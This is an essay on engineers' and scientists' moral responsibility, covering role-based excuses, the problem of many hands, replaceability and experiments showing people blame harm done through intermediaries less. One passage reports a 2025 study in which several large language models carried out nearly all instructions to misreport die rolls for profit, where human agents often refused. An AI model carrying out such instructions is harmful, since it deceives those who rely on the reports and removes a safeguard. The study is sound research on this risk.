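In *Sampler*, a selection of passages from his books, the American engineer Samuel Florman complains that intellectuals blame a technocratic elite that does not exist. He writes that engineers do not make the laws and do not have the money. He thought engineers owed society competence, while the public and its representatives should choose the goals.

Florman points out that extra safety features are easy to design but expensive, and that people have never said safety should come first whatever the cost. Suppose a guard adds £200 to the price of a machine and prevents one serious injury for every 10,000 machines sold. Buyers then pay £2 million for each injury prevented. An engineer can calculate that figure, but she cannot tell from her training whether it is too much.

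Florman wanted young engineers to serve the public interest as they saw it, and he criticised people who enjoy technology but refuse responsibility for its consequences. But he objected to making everyone's safety depend on engineers' consciences, writing that a system that relies on heroism is "neither stable nor efficient".

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the public chooses. Florman called the US Army Corps of Engineers an instrument for carrying out the will of the people, because it is so sensitive to the wishes of Congress. Reason's *Acute Analysis, Flawed Prescriptions*, a review of his work, accepts that Congress may limit the corps's independence but calls it absurd to equate pork-barrel politics with the people's will. An engineer in a private company has even less claim to be carrying out the public's will, because her employer chooses the product and its customers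 choose how to use it, and neither is elected.

### Whether engineers may overrule the public

It is still worrying when engineers decide for everyone else. In *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist*, the mathematician Jacob Bronowski (1956) pointed out that British voters elected 630 members of Parliament to make policy, not the scientists at Harwell, the atomic research centre. He argued that if the public gives scientists a hangman's task, it cannot ask them to be the judge as well. He thought only one scientist, Klaus Fuchs, had ever done what people seem to want when they say scientists should decide what happens to their inventions. Fuchs passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

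In a lecture published in The Public Interest as *Is Technology a Threat to Society?* (2001), Irving Kristol suspected that scientists who talk about their social responsibilities usually just want more power. A 1957 address in Physics Today quotes a milder warning that scientists can have their facts right and still make mistaken moral judgements.

Bronowski thought every scientist had a right, and indeed a duty, to refuse research they found immoral, as a conscientious objector refuses to be a soldier. He wanted governments to make sure that people who refuse can still earn a living. He also wanted scientists to spend much of their time explaining their work to voters, because the public cannot choose ends that it does not understand. Even Winston Churchill, in his directive setting up the British atomic project, wrote that he was personally satisfied with existing explosives. Bronowski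 thought nobody who understood that the new ones would release a million times as much energy could have written that.

His distinction between refusing and overruling answers much of the democratic worry. An engineer who openly declines to build a face recognition system for the police leaves the public free to hire someone else. If she takes the job and secretly makes the system fail on demonstrators' faces, she has overruled the public. The case is harder when the few people who can do the work refuse together, since they may have a veto in practice.

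The worry also depends on some public having made a decision. No electorate asked ArduPilot's developers to give their code to the whole world, and their pledge not to support weapons did not override any decision by voters.

### The executioner of Paris

Arthur Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, examines Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris. Louis XVI appointed Sanson, who served the monarchy until the revolutionaries had him execute the king. He then executed members of each faction that lost power during the Terror, always with the same professional detachment.

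Sanson could have used most of the arguments that lawyers and engineers use. He could have pointed out that he did not pass the sentences, and argued that an executioner who picked his own victims would be more dangerous than one who followed orders. He might even have said that he was not killing anyone, only carrying out a sentence, much as a lawyer may say that she is not misleading the jury, only putting her client's case. Applbaum considers several such arguments, including appeals to consent, fair play and the authority of institutions, and finds them weaker than people suppose. He concludes that institutions and their roles ordinarily cannot make it permissible to do what would otherwise be wrong.

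The career of Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, is awkward for anyone who thinks a professional role excuses indifference to outcomes. The regimes he served killed people for opposite reasons, so they cannot all have been right, yet his role would excuse him for every death.

A defender of roles could reply that a legitimate legal system is different from the Terror. If so, the justification comes from the institution, and someone has to show that the institution is a good one. The philosopher David Luban made this demand of lawyers in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988). A lawyer who does something that would normally be wrong must show that a duty of her role requires it, that the role needs that duty, that the institution needs the role, and that the institution does enough good to be worth having.

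Luban thought criminal defence lawyers could usually meet this demand, because they protect individuals against the state. He found the adversary system much harder to defend in civil cases, where his best argument for it was that the alternatives were no better. Ethics Unwrapped mentions a doctor who examined an injured plaintiff for the other side's insurance company, discovered a life-threatening aneurysm and did not tell the plaintiff. The doctor's role in the lawsuit may explain the silence, but saving an insurer money is a poor reason to risk the plaintiff's life, and civil courts could still work well if doctors had to disclose such findings.

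### Douglas on what a role needs

Douglas asks when a role can relieve someone of an ordinary duty, and whether the role of a scientist ever does. She notes that most roles only add duties. A new parent, for example, takes on duties to the child but keeps all the duties she had to other people. Defence lawyers are an exception, since they do not have to report their clients' past crimes. But they are excused from that duty only because the adversary system gives other people the job of uncovering crime.

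Scientists have professional duties, such as reporting data honestly, answering valid criticism and reviewing colleagues' work, which all serve the search for knowledge. These duties could replace the ordinary duty to think about harm if knowledge mattered more than anything else, but Douglas argues that nobody believes it does. People would not hand over their children for chemical testing, even if that were the only way to learn a chemical's full effects.

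She then looks for someone else who could do this thinking. Outsiders can sometimes control the technology that comes from a discovery, but they have much less control over the effects of the knowledge itself. Scientists also make important choices during their work, such as how to classify an ambiguous result, that may not appear in the published paper. Nobody else is currently in a position to consider what happens if such a choice is wrong.

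Society could try to create the missing overseers. They would have to follow each project throughout and have the authority to change it whenever a choice had serious consequences. The boards that approve research on human subjects do much less, because they review a project at one stage. Douglas concludes that full oversight would destroy scientists' freedom to direct their own work, so they can keep that freedom only by accepting the ordinary duty. Bridgman had feared the opposite, that moral responsibility would take their freedom away.

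Jalloh objects to Douglas's related argument that scientists have a special duty because they are best placed to see the dangers. The person nearest to a drowning child ought to help, Jalloh argues, but only because everyone has a duty to rescue people, and "nearest person" is not a role. This objection barely weakens Douglas's main argument, which is that the scientist's role does not remove a general duty.

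A better objection is that the choice is less stark than Douglas suggests. A government could require permission for a few kinds of dangerous experiment and leave all other research alone. Douglas accepts that scientists can share some of their responsibility in this way. She argues that they cannot hand over all of it and keep the freedom to decide.

### Four questions about a role

Someone who says that her role excuses her should be able to answer these questions:

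1. Is the institution behind the role just, at least in this part of its work?
2. Does someone else hold the duty that the role sets aside?
3. Can that person see the harm and stop it?
4. Does the role forbid her to act, or merely not require it?

Some harms can be so grave that no professional role excuses indifference to them. The New Atlantis notes that somebody designed the furnaces of the Nazi death camps, and no job description could excuse that person. Even when the harm is less grave, if an engineer's role neither requires nor forbids her to act, she can act without breaching it, so the role gives her no reason to stay idle.

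The table applies the questions to Wilson's lawyers and to two invented people. One is a chemist who discovers a cheap way to make a nerve agent. The other is an engineer on a six-week contract with a drone company, hired to help its camera keep one moving person in view. The company sells to police forces in several countries.

| Question | Wilson's lawyers | Chemist | Contract engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
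| Is the institution just? | Broadly | Broadly | Depends on the company and its customers |
| Does someone else hold the duty? | Yes, police and prosecutors | Only in part | Only in part |
| Can they see the harm and stop it? | Not in Logan's case | Perhaps not before publication | Only if they know what the camera can do |
| Does the role forbid acting? | Yes | No | It forbids some disclosures |

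The lawyers' excuse is weaker than one might expect. The police and prosecutors were responsible for finding the murderer, but they thought they already had, so nobody who could free Logan knew that he was innocent. The lawyers' excuse therefore rests on the confidentiality rule and their promise to Wilson. That may be enough to excuse the two men, but the case is also a good reason to reconsider the rule. The American Bar Association's model rules already let a lawyer reveal a secret to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. This exception is relevant to makers because the harm they have to consider is usually still in the future.

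The chemist's editors and government might stop her from publishing, but they may not hear about the discovery until she submits a paper. Scientists expect one another to share important results, which makes caution harder, but her role still allows her to wait, ask for advice or leave out the recipe.

Elden explains in *Should Exempted Engineers in Industry Be Expected to Protect the Public* that American engineers in industry do not need a licence, on the premise that their company takes responsibility for faulty products. That premise does not cover a camera that works perfectly for a secret police force. Export officials may have to approve the sale, but they might not realise, as the contract engineer does, that the camera can now follow one protester through a crowd.

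An engineer cannot say that her profession requires indifference, since *Engineering Ethics* reports that almost all the American engineering societies put public safety first in their codes in the 1970s. Her profession does not forbid her to speak out, either. The ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers considered a group of engineers who had criticised products in public, one of whom had been threatened with dismissal, and held that they had acted within the code if they were sincere. In another case, the same board would not say that engineers always have a duty to go public, and left the decision to their consciences because they might lose their jobs.

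The engineer's contract probably forbids her from publishing the company's code, and the risk of being fired may excuse her from going to the newspapers. But with little effort or risk, she could ask the company who its customers are and tell it in writing what the camera can now do.

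## Whether shared work or a ready replacement is an excuse

The engineer on the six-week drone contract could also argue that she wrote only a small part of the camera's software, so whatever a police force does with it is hardly her doing. She could add that if she had turned the contract down, the company would have hired someone else within the week. People often use these excuses together, but either can be true without the other. A project may be shared by hundreds of specialists whom nobody could replace, and an engineer who works alone may be easy to replace.

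### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He argued that because many officials contribute in many ways to what a modern state does, it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each official had caused, and whether she had acted freely and knowingly.

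Davis thinks more information might solve this problem. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his colleagues use the term more strictly, for cases where it is reasonable to hold only the group responsible. On their definition, investigators could discover everything each person did and still find no individual to blame.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to computing in 1996. She returned to it with Cooper, Moss and colleagues in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which describes four levels of the problem. A software company may have nobody in charge of all the decisions about a product. Separate teams write its parts, often using code from outside. The finished program depends on other programs, and the fault may lie in the hardware instead.

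Nissenbaum's best-known example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer that killed three patients and seriously burned three more. As Davis recounts, investigators searched for the cause for months and found at least two serious coding errors and a faulty microswitch. The machine also lacked hardware interlocks, which might have stopped a dangerous dose, and its error messages were obscure. The manufacturer had tested it inadequately and exaggerated its reliability, and in at least two cases the hospitals were negligent.

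Nissenbaum thought three other habits made it harder to hold anyone to account. Programmers treat bugs as inevitable, people blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them. Cooper and colleagues think machine learning has made all this worse. One group chooses the data, others train and test the model, and another monitors it in use. They often start from a model trained by another company, itself the work of many people. Developers can also blame a harmful error on statistics. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed gap in responsibility for AI systems is just the problem of many hands, unless groups can themselves be responsible agents.

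Even so, Cooper and colleagues regard tracing these harms as a solvable technical problem. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, suggests starting with a narrower description of the outcome. Perhaps nobody counts as the cause of all the damage from the Gulf oil spill, but investigators may be able to say who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, there is no simple answer to who killed the Therac-25's patients, but there probably is one to who decided to do without hardware interlocks.

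Narrower questions divide responsibility, and some division is unavoidable. Braham and van Hees (2017), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, distinguish a void, where nobody is responsible for an outcome, from fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different features of it. They prove that in a large class of situations, a group in which no one person dictates the decision can rule out voids only by allowing fragmentation. At the drone company, the contract engineer might answer for how well the camera follows a person through a crowd, and the sales manager for which police force bought it, but neither would answer for the whole of a protester's arrest. That is still much better than a void, because each has something definite to explain.

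Thompson accepts that this method has a limit, because after investigators have blamed each person for their own mistakes, those mistakes may still look small beside the harm. He therefore wants organisations to appoint people to find dangerous flaws in how the organisation works, and to correct them or recommend changes. If these overseers neglect that job, everyone will know whom to blame next time. They need to be independent and to know the organisation well, which can conflict because the best information often comes from friends on the inside. Thompson also admits that it is ironic to address the problem of many hands by involving more people.

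Thompson does not think overseers can ignore individuals, though. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming anyone by name, and one of its two chairmen later said that a list of culprits would have broken up the commission. Thompson understands the political reasons but thinks that leaving out names made the commission's work less useful to the people who had to prevent the next attack. A drone company that followed his advice might give one officer access to both the engineering plans and the customer list, and make it hard for the sales department to have her dismissed.

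### Taking responsibility for the whole

Luciano Floridi, whose network model Wolf and colleagues adapted for software, makes a more drastic proposal in *Faultless responsibility* (2016). He would give full responsibility, by default, to everyone whose actions helped to cause a harm. If Alice means to cause one thing and Bob another, and the two things together cause a disaster, it does not follow that Alice and Bob meant to cause the disaster. An ethics concerned only with intentions will therefore miss harms that people produce through innocent acts, as when herders each add a few animals to a common pasture and ruin it.

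Floridi's proposal is more plausible as a rule about who should expect to help when something goes wrong, even if most of the people it covers turn out to owe very little. As a theory of blame, it would be absurd, because a volunteer who fixed a minor fault in ArduPilot ten years ago would be as guilty of a war crime as the pilot who used the program to commit one. Floridi borrows his idea from strict liability, which does not require fault, and he allows exceptions to the default. He is more interested in improving the situation of those affected by the harm than in punishing anyone.

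Davis objects to the excuse for a different reason. He lists seven arguments that engineers cannot be responsible for what they do, and he thinks nearly all of them rest on the same mistaken assumption that the facts alone determine who is responsible, when people can also take responsibility.

| Argument | Reply from Davis |
|---|---|
| **Many hands:** outsiders cannot tell who decided what | The people involved know their own part, and can answer for the whole |
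| **Many causes:** the story is too complicated, or has no single cause | Engineers can investigate and fix the fault before anyone settles the blame |
| **Replaceability:** someone else would have done it | Whoever does it is still at fault, and there may be no willing replacement |
| **Institutional constraint:** the employer left no choice | An engineer can refuse, and employers pay engineers to use their judgement |
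| **Individual helplessness:** one engineer cannot defy the market | The profession can set standards for every employer |
| **Individual ignorance:** nobody understands the whole project | Good engineers try to find out, and ignorance excuses them only from blame |
| **Neutrality:** technology has no moral character | Engineers should design against foreseeable misuse |

Davis uses President Truman's motto, "The buck stops here", as an example of taking responsibility for a decision without first working out each person's share in it. Like Zimmerman, he denies that sharing blame must reduce it. If ten engineers split the compensation for an accident, each pays less, but each may still deserve full blame for her own mistake.

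Truman's motto is a slightly awkward example, since Thompson complains that officials sometimes "take responsibility" and then suffer no consequences. Davis answers engineers who decline to take any responsibility by arguing that an engineer who keeps drawing a salary should at least be willing to explain her employer's conduct and accept some of the blame when that conduct deserves it. In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers was already telling its members to leave an enterprise of "questionable character" as soon as practicable.

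That answer works best for people who belong to a profession with such a code. Davis mentions programmers who claim to be artists rather than engineers. They could say they never took on an engineer's responsibilities, but they still have the ordinary duty not to be reckless or negligent, which applies whether or not they volunteer for it.

### Measuring a person's share

People who say they were only one of many may be relying on simple division, as if each of eleven people had done an eleventh of the wrong. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern propose a more careful measure in *Responsibility and Blame*. It depends on how close a person came to deciding the outcome. Let *k* be the smallest number of other changes that would make her contribution decisive. If she was a cause of the outcome, her degree of responsibility is:

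1 / (*k* + 1)

If a person was not a cause of an outcome, her degree of responsibility for it is zero. The original example is an election with eleven voters. Suppose, similarly, that a drone company's eleven directors vote on whether to sell to a secret police force, and the sale goes ahead.

| Vote | Others who must switch first (*k*) | Degree of responsibility of each director in favour |
|---|---|---|
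| 6–5 | 0 | 1 |
| 7–4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 9–2 | 3 | 1/4 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 |

If the board approved the sale 6–5, any director in the majority could have stopped it by changing her vote, but if the vote was 11–0, five of her colleagues would have had to change theirs before hers made any difference. The directors' shares of responsibility do not add up to one, so the measure does not divide a fixed total among them. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

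Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility would be a strange measure of guilt, because a director could halve the guilt of six colleagues by adding a seventh vote for something wrong. They do not claim that it measures guilt. They say their definitions leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, and that moral judgement seems to need both.

They also define a person's degree of blame as the average of her possible degrees of responsibility, weighted by how likely she thought each one was when she acted. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle is loaded with a live round but not which one. The man with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each thought all the rifles equally likely to be the loaded one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. That seems very low for someone who deliberately took part in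 an execution, and it shows how much it matters that the definition leaves out intentions.

The definition is more helpful for the directors. A director who thinks a 6–5 vote and an 11–0 vote equally likely has a degree of blame of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/6, or 7/12. A unanimous result does not reduce her blame to 1/6, because she did not know the result when she voted. Chockler and Halpern suggest that the same calculation can allow for negligence by using what she should have known instead of what she believed.

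A ready replacement also affects the degree of responsibility. Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, and Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later. In a simple model, Suzy's throw becomes decisive only if Billy does not throw, so her degree of responsibility is 1/2. In a more detailed model it can be 1, because Billy's rock never hit the bottle. The result depends on which hypothetical changes the modeller allows.

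Under the simple model, Suzy's degree of responsibility would be only 1/10 if nine people were ready to throw after her. The number of people waiting shows how little difference it would have made if she had not thrown, which is separate from how much blame she deserves. A hired killer who beats nine rivals to a contract does not escape nine-tenths of the blame for the murder merely because one of them would otherwise have committed it.

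### If I don't, someone else will

Someone who says this may be trying to escape blame for what she has done, or she may be trying to decide what to do. It is a poor argument for escaping blame. Davis spells it out in five steps:

1. A cause, or at least a chief cause, must be necessary for its effect.
2. If I do not bring about the harm, someone else will.
3. So the harm does not need me.
4. So I am not a cause, or a chief cause, of it.
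5. Nobody is responsible for what she did not cause.

It seems a person can help cause a harm that would have happened without her. Davis imagines two hunters who accidentally shoot the same bystander at the same moment, each with a bullet that alone would have killed him. Neither bullet was necessary, but it would be odd to say that neither hunter caused the death. Thompson points out that if one person is excused because someone else would have done the work, the same excuse works for her replacement, and then for the replacement's replacement, until nobody is responsible.

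Like the other excuses, "someone else would have done it" would cancel credit along with blame. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2013) discusses Sophie, a charity worker who saves ten lives a week in a job where her replacement would have saved nine. He concludes that she makes a difference of one life a week. That may be a good reason for Sophie to consider another career, but each person she saves still owes her full thanks.

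The argument is much better as a guide to deciding what to do. Bernard Williams described the classic case in 1973. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's job is straining the whole family. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological weapons. George opposes these weapons, but if he refuses, the post will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably advance the research faster.

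Suppose George's work would cause 10 units of harm and his rival's would cause 12, and let *p* be the probability that the laboratory fills the post if George refuses it. Accepting causes 10 units of harm and refusing causes an expected 12*p*, so refusing lowers the expected harm only if *p* is below 10/12, or about 83 per cent. In Williams's story the rival is certain to take the job, so accepting causes 2 fewer units of harm. If the laboratory had only an even chance of finding anyone, refusing would cause an expected 6 units and would be better.

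How much harm each chemist would cause matters as much as the probability that the rival would take the job. If the rival were no keener than George and also caused 10 units of harm, George's refusal would reduce the expected harm whenever there was any chance of the post staying empty. If the rival were less able and caused only 8, refusing would reduce the harm even if he were certain to take the job. A brilliant weapons designer therefore cannot assume that having a ready replacement excuses him just because it would excuse an average designer.

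MacAskill uses similar reasoning to defend some controversial careers, mainly for people who would give away much of their salary. An engineer at a petrochemical company might cause no more carbon emissions than her replacement would, and her donations could do a lot of good. His historical example is Oskar Schindler, who made munitions for the Nazis, deliberately ran his factories inefficiently, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

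But MacAskill does not defend working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard. He also notes that taking a job can change who gets hurt, even if the total harm stays the same. A financial trader, for example, may hurt different people than her replacement would have. He thinks it is acceptable for her to take the job only if she reduces the harm or if the harm is an unintended side effect of a much greater good. This gives little support to the engineer who takes the drone contract just for the money.

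### What the sum leaves out

Williams objected to the calculation even when it is done correctly, because he thought each person is specially responsible for what he does himself, as opposed to what other people do. If George followed the calculation, he would spend his working life on something he deeply opposes because another man happens to be enthusiastic about it. Williams thought this would damage George's integrity, the unity between his actions and the commitments that make him who he is.

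MacAskill accepts this about George but thinks many people differ from him. Some have no deep commitment against the job, and others have one that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner, for example, might refuse to work for a petrochemical company even though she could fight climate change more effectively from inside it. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to pay for Karl Marx's research, and nobody thinks he lacked integrity. This is a good reply to people committed to reducing a harm, but it does not answer someone committed to not making chemical weapons himself, since he has made no mistake about what the job involves.

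Integrity need not always outweigh the consequences, however. Williams also imagined a traveller, Jim, who can save nineteen prisoners from execution by shooting a twentieth. If he refuses, all twenty will die. Williams thought Jim probably should shoot. In George's case, the benefit is smaller and much less certain.

The argument also depends on George staying reluctant for years. MacAskill admits that people who take such jobs may burn out or come to share their colleagues' values. If George has a 40 per cent chance of becoming as keen as his rival, his expected harm rises to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 12, or 10.8 units, and refusing is now better whenever *p* is below 90 per cent. If he stays reluctant and secretly works slowly, he is deceiving his employer. Schindler was surely right to deceive the Nazis in this way, but Bronowski's distinction between refusing and overruling counts against doing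 the same to a democratic government.

The sum also treats *p* as fixed, although *p* depends on what other chemists would do. Suppose that the laboratory will offer the job to the other qualified chemists in turn until one accepts, that each decides independently, and that whoever accepts causes 12 units of harm.

| Other qualified chemists | Chance that each would accept | Chance the post is filled | Expected harm if George refuses |
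|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 20% | 99% | 11.8 |
| 19 | 5% | 62% | 7.5 |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 4.3 |

If George accepts the job, the harm is 10 units. If he refuses and has nineteen fairly willing rivals, he achieves nothing except that someone keener takes the job. Refusing achieves a lot if he has only two rivals, so people with rare skills have more power to prevent harm by refusing. It also achieves something if he has nineteen rivals and nearly all of them object to the work.

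Davis thinks engineers adopted professional codes partly for this reason. An engineer whose employer threatens to replace her can answer that no ethical engineer would do the job, and ask whether the employer really wants an unethical one. He thinks employers will normally find nobody both able and willing to break the profession's standards. That seems optimistic, since George's rival is such a person, and a code can help only with work it forbids. But his argument does give chemists a good reason to decide together what they will refuse, because someone will certainly take the job if all twenty assume that someone else will.

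The chemists would also influence one another's decisions. If George refuses publicly and explains why, some of the others may think harder about the offer. A quiet refusal would lose most of that benefit. If he accepts, they may conclude that even a known opponent of these weapons finds the work acceptable. Comparing George with only one rival leaves out both effects.

The contract engineer may well be easy to replace, so turning the job down might not have kept the camera off the market. But this applies only to her decision to take the contract. Another contractor might have written much the same software without asking who would buy the camera. If the engineer justifies taking the job by saying that someone worse would have done it, she has to ask who the buyers will be.

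## How people misjudge harm done through others

An engineer who asks who the buyers will be may still judge her own part in a harm too kindly, because people tend to blame someone less for causing it when another person carries it out.

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter told each participant to give electric shocks to another person, who was really an actor. Participants were even more likely to comply in a variant where they did only a subsidiary task while someone else gave the shocks. Milgram suggested in 1974 that the extra person put psychological distance between the participant and the victim, which made obeying less of a strain. In *Dirty Work, Clean Hands*, Paharia, Kassam and colleagues (2009) point out that these results show how people behave when they act through others, not how onlookers judge them.

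### Judging a company that uses a go-between

In 2005 the drug company Merck sold two slow-selling cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation. Ovation raised the price, and some patients' monthly bills rose from $160 to $1,100. Merck kept making the drugs.

Paharia and colleagues turned this into a scenario for 150 people recruited online. Some read that company X raised the price of a cancer drug from $3 to $9 a pill. Others read that X sold the drug to company Y, which raised the price to $15. Both groups rated how unethical X had been, from 1 to 10. A third group saw both versions and said which was worse, on a scale from −5 (X raising the price itself) to 5 (X selling the drug).

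The researchers then gave 165 people a story in which a developer either cleaned up only 40 per cent of the toxic waste on a housing site or sold the land to someone who cleaned up none. They also gave 69 people a story in which a power company either cut its pollution controls or sold its plant to a firm that cut them further.

| Story | Company did it itself (rated alone) | Company sold to a firm that did worse (rated alone) | Comparison by people who saw both |
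|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drug | 6.85 | 5.05 | Selling worse, by 0.94 |
| Toxic land | 7.09 | 5.80 | Selling worse, by 1.17 |
| Power plant | 6.92 | 5.21 | Selling worse, by 2.81 |

People who saw one version were more lenient about selling, although it led to more harm. People who saw both thought selling was worse.

In the next experiment, the price rose to $9 in all four versions, so they differed only in how the increase happened. In Kentucky, 518 people each rated one version. Another 43 people, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, rated all four together.

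| What company X did | Rated alone | Rated with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the drug to a firm that raised the price | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Sold it knowing that the firm would raise the price | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Paid a firm to sell it at the higher price under contract | 6.62 | 5.76 |

People in Cambridge were more lenient only when the story left it unclear what X had known or controlled. This is close to Zimmerman's view that a second person matters because other people's actions are hard to foresee and control. People in Kentucky were more lenient even when the contract left the other firm no say over the price.

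Paharia and colleagues call this a bias, but the ratings alone show only that people judge differently when they compare. The researchers accept that comparing can also mislead people by drawing their attention to whatever is easiest to compare. Calling the judgment a mistake therefore requires a moral argument. That argument is strong for the contract, because X knew the price, chose it and profited from it. Some leniency may be right for the plain sale.

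A further experiment, with 142 people, suggests that people are lenient because they don't usually ask why a company has used a go-between. Participants rated the sale 5.42 if they had first read that X might have sold the drug to avoid bad publicity, and 4.40 if they read about this motive only afterwards. Like Zimmerman, the researchers also suspect that people think of blame as a fixed quantity.

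Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, found a similar effect with real money, which is a useful check because ratings cost the rater nothing. His 64 subjects played in groups of four. One player had $10 to divide with a poorer player. She could divide it herself or sell the right to do so to an intermediary, who could not refuse and who recovered the price out of the $10. If she charged the full $10, the poorer player got nothing and the intermediary had no decision to make. A fourth player could then take money from the first player. On average, the fourth player took $5.22 from someone who kept the $10 directly and $4.30 from someone who got it by selling.

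The intermediary had no choice, so his free choice cannot explain that reduction in punishment. But in a version of the game where the first player could allow an intermediary to take money, using one made no reliable difference to the punishment. Coffman also found that people reward charity less when it is done through an intermediary, so his subjects were consistent about credit and blame.

### Letting someone else be selfish

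People also seem to use intermediaries to do what they would rather not do themselves. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three laboratory experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with someone or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when an agent decided, and in many cases close to nothing. One explanation is that the person who hires the agent feels less responsible, while the agent feels that he is just carrying out orders.

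*Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020) found that people who chose to make the decision themselves gave less than agents did. Apparently, some selfish people are willing to act selfishly without an agent.

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) tested whether people delegate to avoid punishment. In their main experiment, 144 students in Zurich played in groups of four. The first player could split 20 points fairly, giving everyone 5, or unfairly, giving 9 each to himself and a second player and 1 each to two receivers. He could also let the second player choose, who gained just as much from the unfair split. One receiver could then give up a point to take away up to seven points from the others.

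A first player who chose the unfair split himself lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. If he delegated and the second player chose the unfair split, the first player lost 1.31 points and the second lost 3.96. The share of first players who delegated was 17 per cent when receivers could not punish anyone and 56 per cent when they could.

Delegating was also the most profitable choice. The second player chose the unfair split 40 per cent of the time, and the first player lost 0.24 points on average when the second player was fair. His expected payoff from delegating was therefore:

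0.4 × (9 − 1.31) + 0.6 × (5 − 0.24) = 5.93 points

A person who chose the unfair split himself could expect only 4.73, and one who chose the fair split only 4.80. In a version with 96 people and ten rounds, delegation rose from 53 per cent in the first half to 66 per cent in the second, and receivers did not become harsher towards it.

Some of this leniency looks reasonable. By delegating, the first player created a 40 per cent risk of the unfair split, and 40 per cent of 4.27 is about 1.7, not far from the 1.31 points he lost. But in another version he could leave the choice to a computerised die with the same 40 per cent risk, and he lost 2.98 points when the die chose the unfair split. Zimmerman would treat equally foreseeable risks alike, whether they came from a person or a die, but the receivers were far more lenient when the first player delegated to a person. They may have expected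 the second player to be fairer than the die. The rules also encouraged them to shift blame, since a receiver who used all seven points could punish the second player more only by punishing the first player less.

### Asking a machine to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied people who hand a task to a machine in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants watched ten die rolls in private and reported the results, so they could easily cheat. They earned one cent for reporting a one and up to six cents for a six. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to use one of three ways to instruct a machine to report them.

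| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

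The most likely explanation is that people cheat more when they don't have to spell it out. Someone who turns a dial to "maximize profit" can tell herself that she only set a goal, which is harder to do if she has to write down the lie by telling the machine to report a six whenever she rolls a one. Some participants may have sincerely believed they were only setting a goal, and the sums were tiny. The result still matters for makers because they design the interface, and one that accepts a goal and works out the means lets users ask for wrongdoing without admitting it.

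In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. They classed about a quarter of their instructions as dishonest, and there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked people to. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 per cent of the requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 per cent. Human agents often reported honestly instead, even though they would have earned more by complying. AI companies have since replaced these models, and even these models complied much less when the user's instructions included an explicit ban on misreporting. Still, a human intermediary who can refuse is a safeguard, so anyone who replaces that person with a machine needs to supply another safeguard.

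Delegating to machines does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation when people delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group faces a shared risk. The effect probably depends a good deal on the task and on what the person has to tell the agent.

### How AI engineers describe their part

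In all these experiments, strangers played roles the researchers had made up. In *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) asked 27 people who build AI about their actual work. The group included employees of eight companies, university researchers and contributors to open-source projects. They readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought that dealing with the harm was a job for someone outside their own team.

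One engineer, whose work many others build on, compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer then uses to make gun barrels. "I don't know how I stop [harm]," he said, "because I didn't make the gun." Another built translation demos out of open-source components. He did not take full responsibility for the software framework, because others had written it, or for biased translations, because he thought "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A technical lead at a company that makes virtual-reality products for defence clients was much closer to the users, but programme managers dealt with the customers, so he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

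Widder and Nafus connect this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can work on without knowing the details of the rest. Modularity is often good engineering, but it can make not knowing the customers seem like good engineering too. A researcher who worked on AI for the military worried about bias inside the weapons, but less about whom his customers would point them at. At another company, engineers often filled in the ethics assessments. A colleague who talked to customers thought he might do it better, but said it was not his role.

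The same engineers often saw the harm clearly when they stepped outside that role. When acquaintances asked one of them whether his work in AI was getting people killed by drones, he felt he could not deny it, even though he worked on a general-purpose framework. Another engineer watched a client's videos of garment workers, who worked from six in the morning to nine at night, and realised that the system her team had been asked for would record their breaks as doing nothing. The team stalled until the client gave up. The delay may have protected the workers, but Bronowski recommended refusing openly, and the client could have taken the same videos to another company without ever hearing an objection.

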